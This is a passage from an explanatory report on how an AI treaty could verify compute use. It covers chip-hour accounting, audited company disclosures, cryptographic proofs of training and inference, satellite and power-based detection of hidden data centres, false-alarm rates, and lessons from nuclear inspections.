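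Nobody has tested the complete recorder. The published design includes a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second of a typical outside link. Many of the parts work at full speed elsewhere. For example, the German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp its trading traffic, and university researchers have cleaned packet headers at 100 gigabits per second with a programmable switch. Cankaya notes that nobody has built the cleaning function into fixed circuits, which a treaty would probably require because they are harder to attack than software. The designers expect that a few engineers could build a small demonstration in a few months, using one AI server, a recorder and a second server for replay. It would show whether the recorder and exact replay work together, but not whether guards and sensors can keep data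 from leaving a large site by other routes.

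## Can a developer's own logs and proofs replace outside measurement?

A developer can produce evidence for a verifier as part of its ordinary work, without the verifier having to schedule an inspection. The developer's software can log who ran which job on which chips, and can attach a cryptographic proof to a training step or a chatbot's answer. These logs and proofs can support the claim that a declared job ran as described, but they can't show that the chips did nothing else, so the verifier still needs its own measurements.

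### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting subtracts the chip-hours of the logged jobs from the chip-hours that the cluster had:

unexplained hours = chips × hours in the period − chip-hours of all logged jobs

The 1,000-chip cluster has 720,000 chip-hours (also called GPU-hours) in a 30-day month. If the logged jobs add up to 690,000, the operator still has to explain 30,000, or 4.2%, which is equivalent to about 42 chips running all month. At 40% utilisation, those hours are enough for about 4.3 × 10²² operations, and a year of such months would come to about 5% of the European threshold. On a 100,000-chip cluster with the same 4.2% gap, the unexplained hours could be enough to pass the threshold in about ten weeks.

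The gap alone is no reason for suspicion, because chips break down, wait for work or stand by as spares. But the verifier needs evidence that the 30,000 hours were idle. A job log is poor evidence, because an idle chip has no job to record.

Errors in the other two numbers can hide more hours than the gap. If the logged jobs took 5% less time than the operator claims, another 34,500 hours were available for other work. If the building contains 50 chips that are missing from the inventory, the calculation omits 36,000 hours.

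Nor can the verifier use unprotected telemetry to confirm the log, because the operator could falsify both.

### What would a company log and publish?

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, apply this kind of accounting to whole AI companies. They want companies to slow AI development by moving compute from research on more capable models to other uses, such as serving customers. Outsiders could trust a company's promise to do this only if they knew where its compute went.

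Under the proposal, each job gets a database entry with its chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other details depend on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | Who ran it | What it used | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
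| Inference for the company itself | Access key | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens, transcript | The jobs it monitors |

The company doesn't log transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid it from keeping their data, so an auditor can't review that inference later.

The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into "capabilities" work and everything else. Capabilities work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also improves safety. It includes training, experiments with algorithms, preparing data, and any internal inference that supports these. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the category precisely and that many cases are borderline.

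Dividing chip hours into capabilities work and other work is different from dividing them into training and inference. A chip that generates practice data for the next model is doing inference, but its hours count as capabilities work. Power measurements can't distinguish those hours from hours the same model spends answering customers, so the developer's log provides information that outside measurement can't.

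Finally, the company publishes the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company before and after it shifts its compute:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer inference | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
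| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

An independent auditor checks the company's whole disclosure. The company also publishes its method, its conversion rates between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen in proportion to their compute.

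### Could audits limit the error to 6%?

Dean and Larsen consider this baseline too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put the system under "significant adversarial pressure". A company with no limit on its research gains little by misreporting it, but under a cap, every misclassified hour gives the company an extra hour of research. They argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6% even under this pressure.

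The 6% is an estimate based on argument rather than a measured error rate. On their blog, Larsen and Dean say they published the proposal quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". In their example, the company reports 7% of its compute as idle. If the auditor had to accept that report without evidence, the company could hide more than 6% in this category alone, so the auditor needs independent evidence for at least part of the idle time.

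Sampling works better for the research projects. If the auditor examines 30 of them and finds all 30 in the right category, it can be 95% confident that less than 9.5% of that category's compute is misclassified. After the shift, the category is 11% of the company's compute, so the possible error is about 1% of the total. This assumes that the auditor can recognise a misclassified project. Customer inference is a bigger risk because it is 51% of the compute, and a 12% error within it would use up the entire 6%.

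Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. Larsen and Dean consider a cap of 15% on capabilities work. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows but still a large cut from 66%. For a limit on a single training run, however, 6% is a lot. On 100,000 chips, it amounts to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations a month, enough to pass the European threshold in under two months.

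To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen also suggest that companies include the disclosure first in the safety framework that California's 2025 law requires, and later in their financial disclosures, where false statements carry real liability. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully as a result, which should reduce honest mistakes. But they acknowledge that executives might still lie and that staff might hide work from leadership.

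A state that runs its own data centres does not face that liability. For agreements between rival states, Cankaya expects that checking only totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model or the split between training and inference, won't be enough.

### Checking training while it runs

An auditor also needs to know whether a logged job did what its entry claims. One way is to re-execute sampled records afterwards. In contrast, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check a training run while it is still going on. Their software works in five steps:

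1. Before each update of the weights, it records a hash of the training data for that update. It also records short summaries of the current weights and of the optimizer's state, which is the information that the optimizer carries from one update to the next.
2. The chips perform the update.
3. The software summarises the new weights and optimizer state, signs the record and adds it to a chain. Each record depends on the ones before it, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain.
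4. For a random 1% of updates, the chips repeat the calculation from a saved copy, and the software compares the results.
5. The verifier later reads the chain. It checks that each update starts where the previous one ended, and that the chain leads to the finished model.

Recording all the weights at every update would be too slow. The software first compresses each matrix of weights, θ, by multiplying it by a fixed, much narrower matrix, Q:

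sketch = θ × Q

Suppose a row of θ contains only the weights 2 and 1, and Q has one column with the values 0.6 and 0.8. The sketch is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. If somebody changes the first weight to 2.5, the sketch becomes 2.3. Changing only one of the weights always changes the sketch. Liu and Sharma prove that in a real model, a change that doesn't affect the sketch has to alter many weights at once. They also tried to alter a model's behaviour while keeping its sketch the same, and the sketch detected every altered model they report.

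The random repeats catch updates that don't follow the declared procedure. If k updates are false, the chance of repeating at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 1% for a single false update, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. So the method is much better at detecting a sustained departure from the declared training than an isolated one. When Liu and Sharma secretly added, removed or swapped training data in experiments, the detection rates closely matched the theory.

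On a model with 2 billion weights, split across two chips, the checks added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. If the same held for the 1,000-chip cluster, a 290-day run would take up to 345 days. The verifier's share of the work can run on one core of an ordinary processor.

The weak point is the program that signs the records, because it runs on the operator's machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the operator can't forge its behaviour or modify it undetected. They designed the system mainly so that researchers could trust each other's published results, and the assumption may be good enough for that. It is much harder to rely on when the operator is a state with skilled engineers and months to study the program.

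A verifier could avoid this problem by repeating the updates on its own chips, but different chips round numbers differently. Shavit's proposal needed an allowance for these differences but left its size open. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets the allowance by experiment. It runs the same training on different chips and compares the gradients, the corrections calculated for each weight. The verifier later rejects a stretch of training if its gradients differ from the verifier's by more than those of honest runs differed from each other.

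With fixed training settings, this test wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time. It also detected every form of cheating that Su and colleagues tried, while the older proof-of-learning method that Shavit borrowed failed in at least one case. The procedure added 14.3% to the computation. However, Su and colleagues designed it for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The customer already knows the data and the settings, and the method doesn't keep the data private in a dispute, so a frontier developer would be very unlikely to accept those terms.

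### Proving that a model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a claim about secret data without seeing the data. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that applies this method to inference. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, FlashProve proves that a specific model generated a specific reply.

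The operator first commits to the model's weights. This takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. For each request, the operator's chips produce a separate proof, which is about 19 megabytes for 1,024 tokens. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

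Making the proofs takes about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The operator would need at least 72,000 more chips to prove every answer from the 1,000-chip cluster.

Proving only a random sample of answers takes much less compute. One H100 proves about 110 tokens per second, so 3,200 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take it about eight hours, compared with about seven minutes of chip time for ordinary inference. With these proofs, the verifier doesn't need to see the weights or have a secure room to rerun them in. As with recorded traffic, the operator must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will pick.

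The proof ties an answer to the committed weights but doesn't by itself show which model those weights are from. For an open model such as Maverick, the verifier can check by computing a commitment from the public weights and comparing it with the developer's. If the model is secret, the verifier learns only that the same weights produced each answer, unless someone it trusts has examined them.

The guarantee also depends on the software. The team used a proof assistant to establish that the protocol accepts only true claims. But Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the protocol and the running code all agree, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

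### How close are proofs of training?

A proof of training has to cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, and a large run repeats all three a huge number of times. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang review existing systems in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. One takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights. Proofs of full training have reached only models with tens of millions of weights. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, a rate at which a one-second step would take nearly six days.

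Existing systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips perform. The proofs require exact arithmetic, but chips round their results, so the developer must first convert the model to a format without rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for inference but not for verifying training, where the aim is to establish what the chips did.

One proposed design would prove only randomly chosen parts of a run. The operator commits to its data, starting weights and training procedure in advance. The chips hash selected intermediate results as they train. The auditor later picks a step, and the operator repeats it on its own chips. A program then checks samples of the arithmetic, including the rounding, and produces a proof that the samples match the earlier hashes.

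For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, this would add an estimated 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that comes from making the chips give exactly the same result each time, which slowed training by 1.6–8.2% on a model with 7 billion weights. The estimate excludes the cost of generating the proofs. It also doesn't hold for runs that split single layers across several chips, because the available ways of making those runs repeatable cut the bandwidth between chips by 64–89%.

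Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept for the zero-knowledge design within about 36 months of June 2026, and list 13 problems to solve first. Even then, the design would not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. They acknowledge that frontier models increasingly depend on mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning. A treaty signed in 2027 therefore couldn't rely on zero-knowledge proofs for the training runs that would probably matter most.

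### Work that no proof covers

Even if all these proofs were easy to produce, they would cover only the work the operator chose to declare. Suppose the operator of the 1,000-chip cluster supplies valid proofs for a training run on 700 chips and for customer inference on 250. The other 50 chips could be idle or could be training a secret model, and the proofs would be equally valid in both cases.

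The 950 declared chips aren't fully accounted for either, because a proof of a calculation doesn't show how long the chips spent on it. If the 690,000 logged hours are based on 40% utilisation, software that reached 50% could do the same work in 552,000. The proofs would still be valid, and the operator would have 138,000 spare hours on top of the 30,000 that the log doesn't explain.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI development, even one that doesn't mention compute, depends on ruling out hidden work as well as checking declared work. For example, if a company promises to wait before using a new model internally, the auditor has to know that the model isn't running on unmonitored chips.

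Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include an outside measurement in their design because an operator that supplied every commitment could invent a consistent set of records for a training run that never took place. They want the auditor to own a network tap on the links between servers. The operator's records would then have to reproduce the messages the tap captured.

The same tap could help reveal undeclared training if the agreement required the operator to explain all the captured messages, not just those from the declared run. A hidden run spread over several servers would then leave a lot of unexplained traffic, but one that fits inside a single server would leave none, because the tap doesn't capture messages between chips in the same server.

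A current probe is more useful for those chips and for the 30,000 supposedly idle hours. Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training on one chip that was supposed to be running only declared inference. A power total is less helpful on busy chips, since the worst-case bound on hidden work for the A100 exceeded the chip's entire 16-bit capacity. For busy chips, the verifier would need to combine the tap or the probe with re-running sampled records, and count only the hours that efficient software would need for each job.

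Logs, proofs, probes and taps cover only the chips that the operator has listed. If the operator keeps 5,000 unlisted chips in another building, the verifier has to find that site some other way.

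## What can be seen of a site that the verifier cannot enter?

The verifier has no probe, network tap or job log for those 5,000 unlisted chips, so it has to rely on outside evidence, such as satellite images, electricity records, chip sales and what employees will tell it. With this evidence, it can often tell whether a very large site is a data centre. It usually has to rely on estimates to judge whether the site holds AI chips, and only human sources provide much evidence of whether those chips are training a model.

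### How large does a site have to be to stand out?

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems:

- **Preventing escape:** stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** making sure that all new chips go to monitored sites.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

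Koopmanschap and Barten then ask how well each solution would work as violations come to need less compute. They expect that detecting hidden capacity will fail first, because a small data centre looks like an ordinary building.

Site size is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, so the cooling equipment is the clearest sign from above. The last column of this table assumes 40% utilisation, as in earlier sections.

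| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found | Time to 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 8 years |

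A 10,000-chip site needs only about 2,000 square metres. Just 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual.

The 10-megawatt limit comes mainly from one test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But some larger sites are also hard to recognise. According to *Methodology*, the research organisation Epoch AI's explanation of how it tracks AI data centres, Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

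A utility would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts but could not tell from the load's size alone that the customer was running AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are larger than that. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also use power around the clock, as do at least 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. The verifier needs the utility's cooperation to see the records, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that states could share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive.

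Whether a 10-megawatt limit is good enough depends on the rule being verified. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. A hundred H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 290 days, inside a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. More compute also fits under the limit each year. Scher and Thiergart cite a yearly improvement of about 1.6 times in chip performance per watt. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold 16,000 H100-equivalents after one year and about 41,000 after three.

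### What does public evidence reveal about the largest sites?

The largest known sites are about 100 times the limit. Epoch AI lists 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, which excludes cooling. The largest by power is Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, in Memphis, draws slightly less but has the most compute, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

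Epoch finds candidates through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then looks for three features together: cooling equipment, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It estimates the power from the cooling:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Counting a data center's cooling units gives an estimate of how much heat the site can remove, including heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Misidentifying the type of cooling can make the estimate badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so its first estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that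 size.

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, estimated at 946 megawatts, that is a range of about 680 to 1,320 megawatts.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a figure of about 15%, based on 13 American sites. *How to Catch a GPU* still uses that figure, so it understates how much public evidence can now reveal.

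But the 46% is not a detection rate, because Epoch mostly looks for the biggest sites, and most of those it covers are in the United States, where permits are often public. Sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. The missing 54% includes many sites that nobody has tried to find, and a verifier can't tell from the total whether any of them are deliberately hidden.

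### From a building to the chips inside

The evidence becomes weaker once the verifier has found a building and wants to know what it contains:

| Evidence | Is it a data centre? | Does it hold AI chips? | Is it training a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Usually clear above 10 MW | Indirect, from the amount of cooling | No |
| Electricity records | Narrow the search | No | Not without much faster readings |
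| Chip sales and customs records | Sometimes give a location | Often identify the owner, but not the site | No |
| External network traffic | Weak | Weak | Very weak |
| Human sources | Yes, if somebody talks | Yes, if somebody talks | Yes, if somebody talks |

Heat shows that a site is operating, but not what kind of chips it uses. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) presents a thermal image, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, that shows warm cooling systems and transformers at a large bitcoin-mining data centre.

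Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what an outsider can learn about a site in a rival state. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* concludes that two of the campus's three zones are for AI because only those two have enough cooling. In March 2026, one building had its cooling towers, but Epoch saw no water vapour above them and a crane was still in place. By May, moving fans had left coloured marks in the images and cars were parked outside, so Epoch classed the building as operational.

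Epoch puts the Horinger campus at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. The compute figure depends on which chips are inside, which Epoch had to estimate from Huawei's products and their availability. Compute per megawatt varies widely between chips. On Epoch's figures, Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240. A verifier that knew the power but assumed the wrong chips could misjudge the compute by a factor of 2.6.

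Sales records can help identify the chips. The draft treaty provides for collecting several years of these records from chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. But an owner may have dozens of sites, and some records are much less specific. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for chip ownership attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group.

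### From chips to training

A site's cooling towers look the same whether its AI chips are training a model, serving customers or doing both. Outsiders may not even know who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* states with confidence that Google owns the chips there but marks Google DeepMind's use of them as "speculative".

Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the number of operations a site performs from its energy use. They warn that this may reveal only large violations, and the later A100 measurements suggest that even this expectation is optimistic. Even an accurate total would not distinguish training from inference. The cycle in power draw that training produces might distinguish them, but the detector of Kimpson and colleagues needs a suitable meter at the site.

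Network traffic outside the building is even less informative. The heavy traffic from training stays on the internal network, so an outside observer sees only occasional transfers, such as downloads of data or uploads of a finished model. A site doing secret work may not use a public link even for those.

The remaining source of information is the people involved, any of whom might reveal a prohibited run, deliberately or by accident. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably omit many staff who built or maintained the data centres. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information and in one case paid three people a total of $83 million.

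However, a state can restrict a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched group. Baker and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could reveal the project. A lack of whistleblowers is therefore weak evidence that a state is complying.

### Why checks at declared sites depend on finding the others

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if hidden sites go undetected, the verifier sees only the compute that operators "choose to show". Splitting work between monitored and unmonitored sites generally weakens the evidence from both.

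Small violations can add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as halving the threshold for each part of the verification. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, the verifier would then have to rule out 5 × 10²⁴ at undeclared sites. The 5,000 unlisted chips could perform that many in a month while drawing about 5 megawatts, half the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

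How much undeclared compute would matter is uncertain. The blog post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a developer with about 5% of its compute at secret sites might keep training at nearly normal efficiency, despite fairly strict checks on the other 95%. This estimate is rough, since it rests on about a week of research. The post also reports that intelligence agencies' past counts of hidden assets, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of 15%. AI compute is probably easier to count than missiles, but the error would have to fall to a third of that to detect a hidden 5%.

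The gaps in the chip records are of similar size. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million chips that still have no named owner. That remainder is 5% of the total, or roughly as much compute as Colossus 2, and they treat it as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule one out.

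Chips can leave the records through smuggling. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, was about 3% of the world's AI compute. If they all worked together at 40% utilisation, they would pass the European threshold in about ten and a half hours. They are probably spread over many owners and sites, so the estimate is better evidence of gaps in the records than of the compute available to any single project.

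New chips are easier to track than existing ones. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, the verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today, though they don't examine how rival states would check each other's tracking.

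A small hidden site may also matter less over time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would already have less than 1% of the compute at Colossus 2. Such a site may be tolerable if an agreement aims only to stop one state from overtaking the rest. But if the agreement aims to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, the verifier has to find smaller and smaller sites as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that level.

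### How far do researchers trust these methods?

Wasil and colleagues call satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers a "valuable starting point". These methods need no permission from the suspected state, and states have often used them to check other kinds of agreement. But they can miss compute that is disguised or spread over several smaller sites, so Wasil and colleagues recommend combining the methods.

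Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and public information "merely supplemental", because a determined state could get around them. They rate whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as full layers of verification that could in principle cover every subgoal, although they call the effectiveness of all three unclear. The two kinds of evidence can reinforce each other, because a state that hides a building from satellites may need specialist contractors, and each contractor is another possible source.

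Later work has clarified the strengths and limits without overturning either assessment. Epoch's larger database shows that outsiders can find and measure many very large sites when nobody is hiding them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines a more extreme case, a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It finds this technically feasible only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need much hands-on maintenance. Satellites would probably reveal the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to detect. The paper considers hidden sites on land easier for a state, so its findings are only partly reassuring.

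Hidden compute is hardest for satellites to detect when it is spread over many small sites, but someone still has to buy the chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) therefore recommends financial and procurement intelligence, which it compares to the way banks detect large sums split into small payments. It concludes that no single tool would defeat a determined state.

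Baker and colleagues expect satellite images to be most useful when inspectors can then visit suspect sites. A verifier with no right to inspect may know where a building is and how much power it uses, but be unable to find out what its chips are computing.

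## What follows an alarm if the verifier cannot order a visit?

A monitor that runs continuously will eventually raise an alarm at an honest site. The power tracker reacts to any steady rhythm, and a signature check reacts to any work outside its reference, so an alarm is only a reason for suspicion. The verifier then has to find out what the chips were doing, often after the work has ended. Some arms-control agreements allow an inspection at this point. A verifier that can't send inspectors has to rely on questions, records and further measurements, which is practical only if there are few enough alarms to investigate.

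### How many alarms will be false?

Kimpson and colleagues set a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, so one honest site would produce about three false alarms a day, and 100 sites nearly 300. Their day-long test combines the windows and has a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day. At that rate, 100 honest sites would produce about one false alarm every ten days, which a small team could investigate.

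How likely an alarm is to be right also depends on how common violations are:

chance that an alarm is right = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the share of hidden runs that the test detects within a day, f is the false-alarm rate per day, and b is the share of site-days with hidden training. In the simulations, d was 87% for the most effective hiding strategy. Suppose b is one in 1,000, which is roughly equivalent to one five-week run a year among 100 sites. In a million site-days, the test would then raise 870 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 47% of alarms would be correct.

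The false-alarm rate is itself uncertain. The simulated rate was 0.15%, but it comes from only three false alarms, and the true rate could be as high as 0.44%. The table shows how often an alarm would be right at each rate:

| Site-days with hidden training | 0.1% false alarms | 0.15% false alarms | 0.44% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 85% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 37% | 17% |
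| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 5% | 2% |

If an agreement works well and cheating is rare, most alarms will be false. Even so, an alarm that is right 47% of the time is a good reason to look further, because the chance of cheating was only 0.1% before the alarm.

The simplest way to investigate further is to wait a day. A hidden run usually lasts for weeks and keeps much the same rhythm, so if training caused the first alarm, the test will probably flag the site again. A site with no hidden run has a 0.1% chance of a second false alarm the next day, unless something persistent, such as a faulty power unit, causes both. Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the alarm threshold from each site's own readings to allow for such loads. Waiting also lets a hidden run continue, and 41,000 H100s can do about a seventh of the European compute threshold in a day.

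A cheating operator could also use a flood of false alarms to persuade the verifier to disregard them, according to a reader's comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of Cankaya's proposal on the forum LessWrong.

### What can the verifier do without a visit?

The techniques in earlier sections suggest a series of responses, each more intrusive than the last. Suppose the 1,000-chip cluster is meant to serve a chatbot, and one night its meter shows a line at 0.8 Hz from 2 a.m. to 5 a.m.

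1. **Ask for an explanation.** The operator replies that the chips were summarising a large batch of documents. Such a job can have a regular rhythm, so this is plausible, but a dishonest operator could say the same.
2. **Open stored records.** The operator committed to its records before the alarm, so it can't add a batch job to them afterwards. Cankaya expects captured traffic to identify each pass through a model and the hardware and time that produced it. The verifier can therefore go straight to the hours in question.
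3. **Re-run declared work.** The verifier repeats a sample of the summaries to see whether it gets the recorded results. The operator could also repeat the whole job on the original chips with the meter running. If the line at 0.8 Hz doesn't return, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.
4. **Add sensors.** Separate meters for each part of the site would show where the rhythm comes from, if it is still there. A current probe could then examine a few of those chips more closely.
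5. **Request access.** The verifier asks to see one room or one set of machines, and the operator may refuse.

An alarm makes the second and third steps much more efficient, because the verifier then knows where to sample. If a tenth of the records from those three hours are false and the rest of the year's are accurate, the verifier needs about 87,000 random checks across the whole year for a 95% chance of finding a false record, but only 29 if it samples just those three hours.

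But hidden training that sends nothing out of the building may leave no false record. The verifier then has to compare the recorded work with the 3,000 chip-hours available that night. If efficient software could have produced the summaries in 900 chip-hours, the operator has to account for the other 2,100. Its software may be slow or some chips may have been idle, so the gap justifies the next step but doesn't prove a violation.

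The first step also warns the operator, so the verifier should have the commitments for the period before it asks any questions. The warning then does little harm to evidence of past activity, although an operator training in secret may stop before anyone can add a sensor. Stopping delays the run, which is useful even if the verifier never learns what happened.

The verifier could add sensors without a visit by having the operator's staff install them on camera. Alternatively, the agreement could require extra sensors to be installed at the start and switched on only after an alarm. Neither helps if the operator refuses to cooperate at all.

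A verifier learns more from a refusal if honest operators would rarely refuse. If, for illustration, 90% of cheating operators and 30% of honest ones would turn down a request for access, a refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 47% to about 72%. The request should be narrow, because if it threatens military or commercial secrets, honest operators will refuse almost as often as dishonest ones, and the verifier will learn very little.

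### How nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also gets ambiguous findings. Baker and colleagues cite the agency as saying that a common response is "to re-establish the physical inventory" of the facility, which means inspectors measure the material again. This takes a lot of time and money.

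After an alarm, an AI verifier could recount the chips to see whether any were missing or had been added, but the count wouldn't show what the chips had computed. An inspector who arrives a month late can still find that plutonium is missing, whereas a finished training run may leave behind only a file of weights that the operator can move or delete. The AI verifier therefore has to rely on the committed records as the IAEA relies on the stock of material.

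The agency can also visit, but usually not by surprise. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, requires at least 24 hours' notice for some "ad hoc" inspections and at least a week for others, as quoted in a presentation from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025). The state may send representatives with the inspectors, provided the representatives don't delay them. A day's notice is acceptable for material that is hard to move and easy to detect, but an operator can stop a training run in minutes.

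If the IAEA has serious doubts, it can request a special inspection, which Heinonen (2010), in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, describes as an intrusive visit made when the agency judges a state's information inadequate. Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, argues that its reluctance to use this power puts its authority in question. The agency requested a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) nevertheless treat the case as a precedent for their draft AI treaty, which would also allow challenge inspections like those under the chemical weapons treaty.

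A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives the IAEA wider access but limits how the agency may use it. According to PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training course from a US national laboratory, the agency must not "mechanistically or systematically" check everything a state declares. It may visit certain places selectively to make sure they hold no undeclared material. A similar rule in an AI agreement could let verifiers request access only for the time and place of an unexplained alarm.

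The IAEA's experience suggests that a verifier with a legal right to visit still needs the steps that come before a visit. The IAEA has used its strongest power so rarely that a state may reasonably doubt the agency will use it again, so most anomalies have to be settled with measurements and explanations.

### Three inspections or seven?

Nuclear test bans are a closer comparison, because they rely on permanent sensors that can detect an event without always identifying it. *Proving the Negative*, an article in the strategy and defence magazine War on the Rocks, describes how a dispute over on-site inspections blocked a comprehensive ban in 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. A visit could settle the question but would also give the visitors a chance to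 spy.

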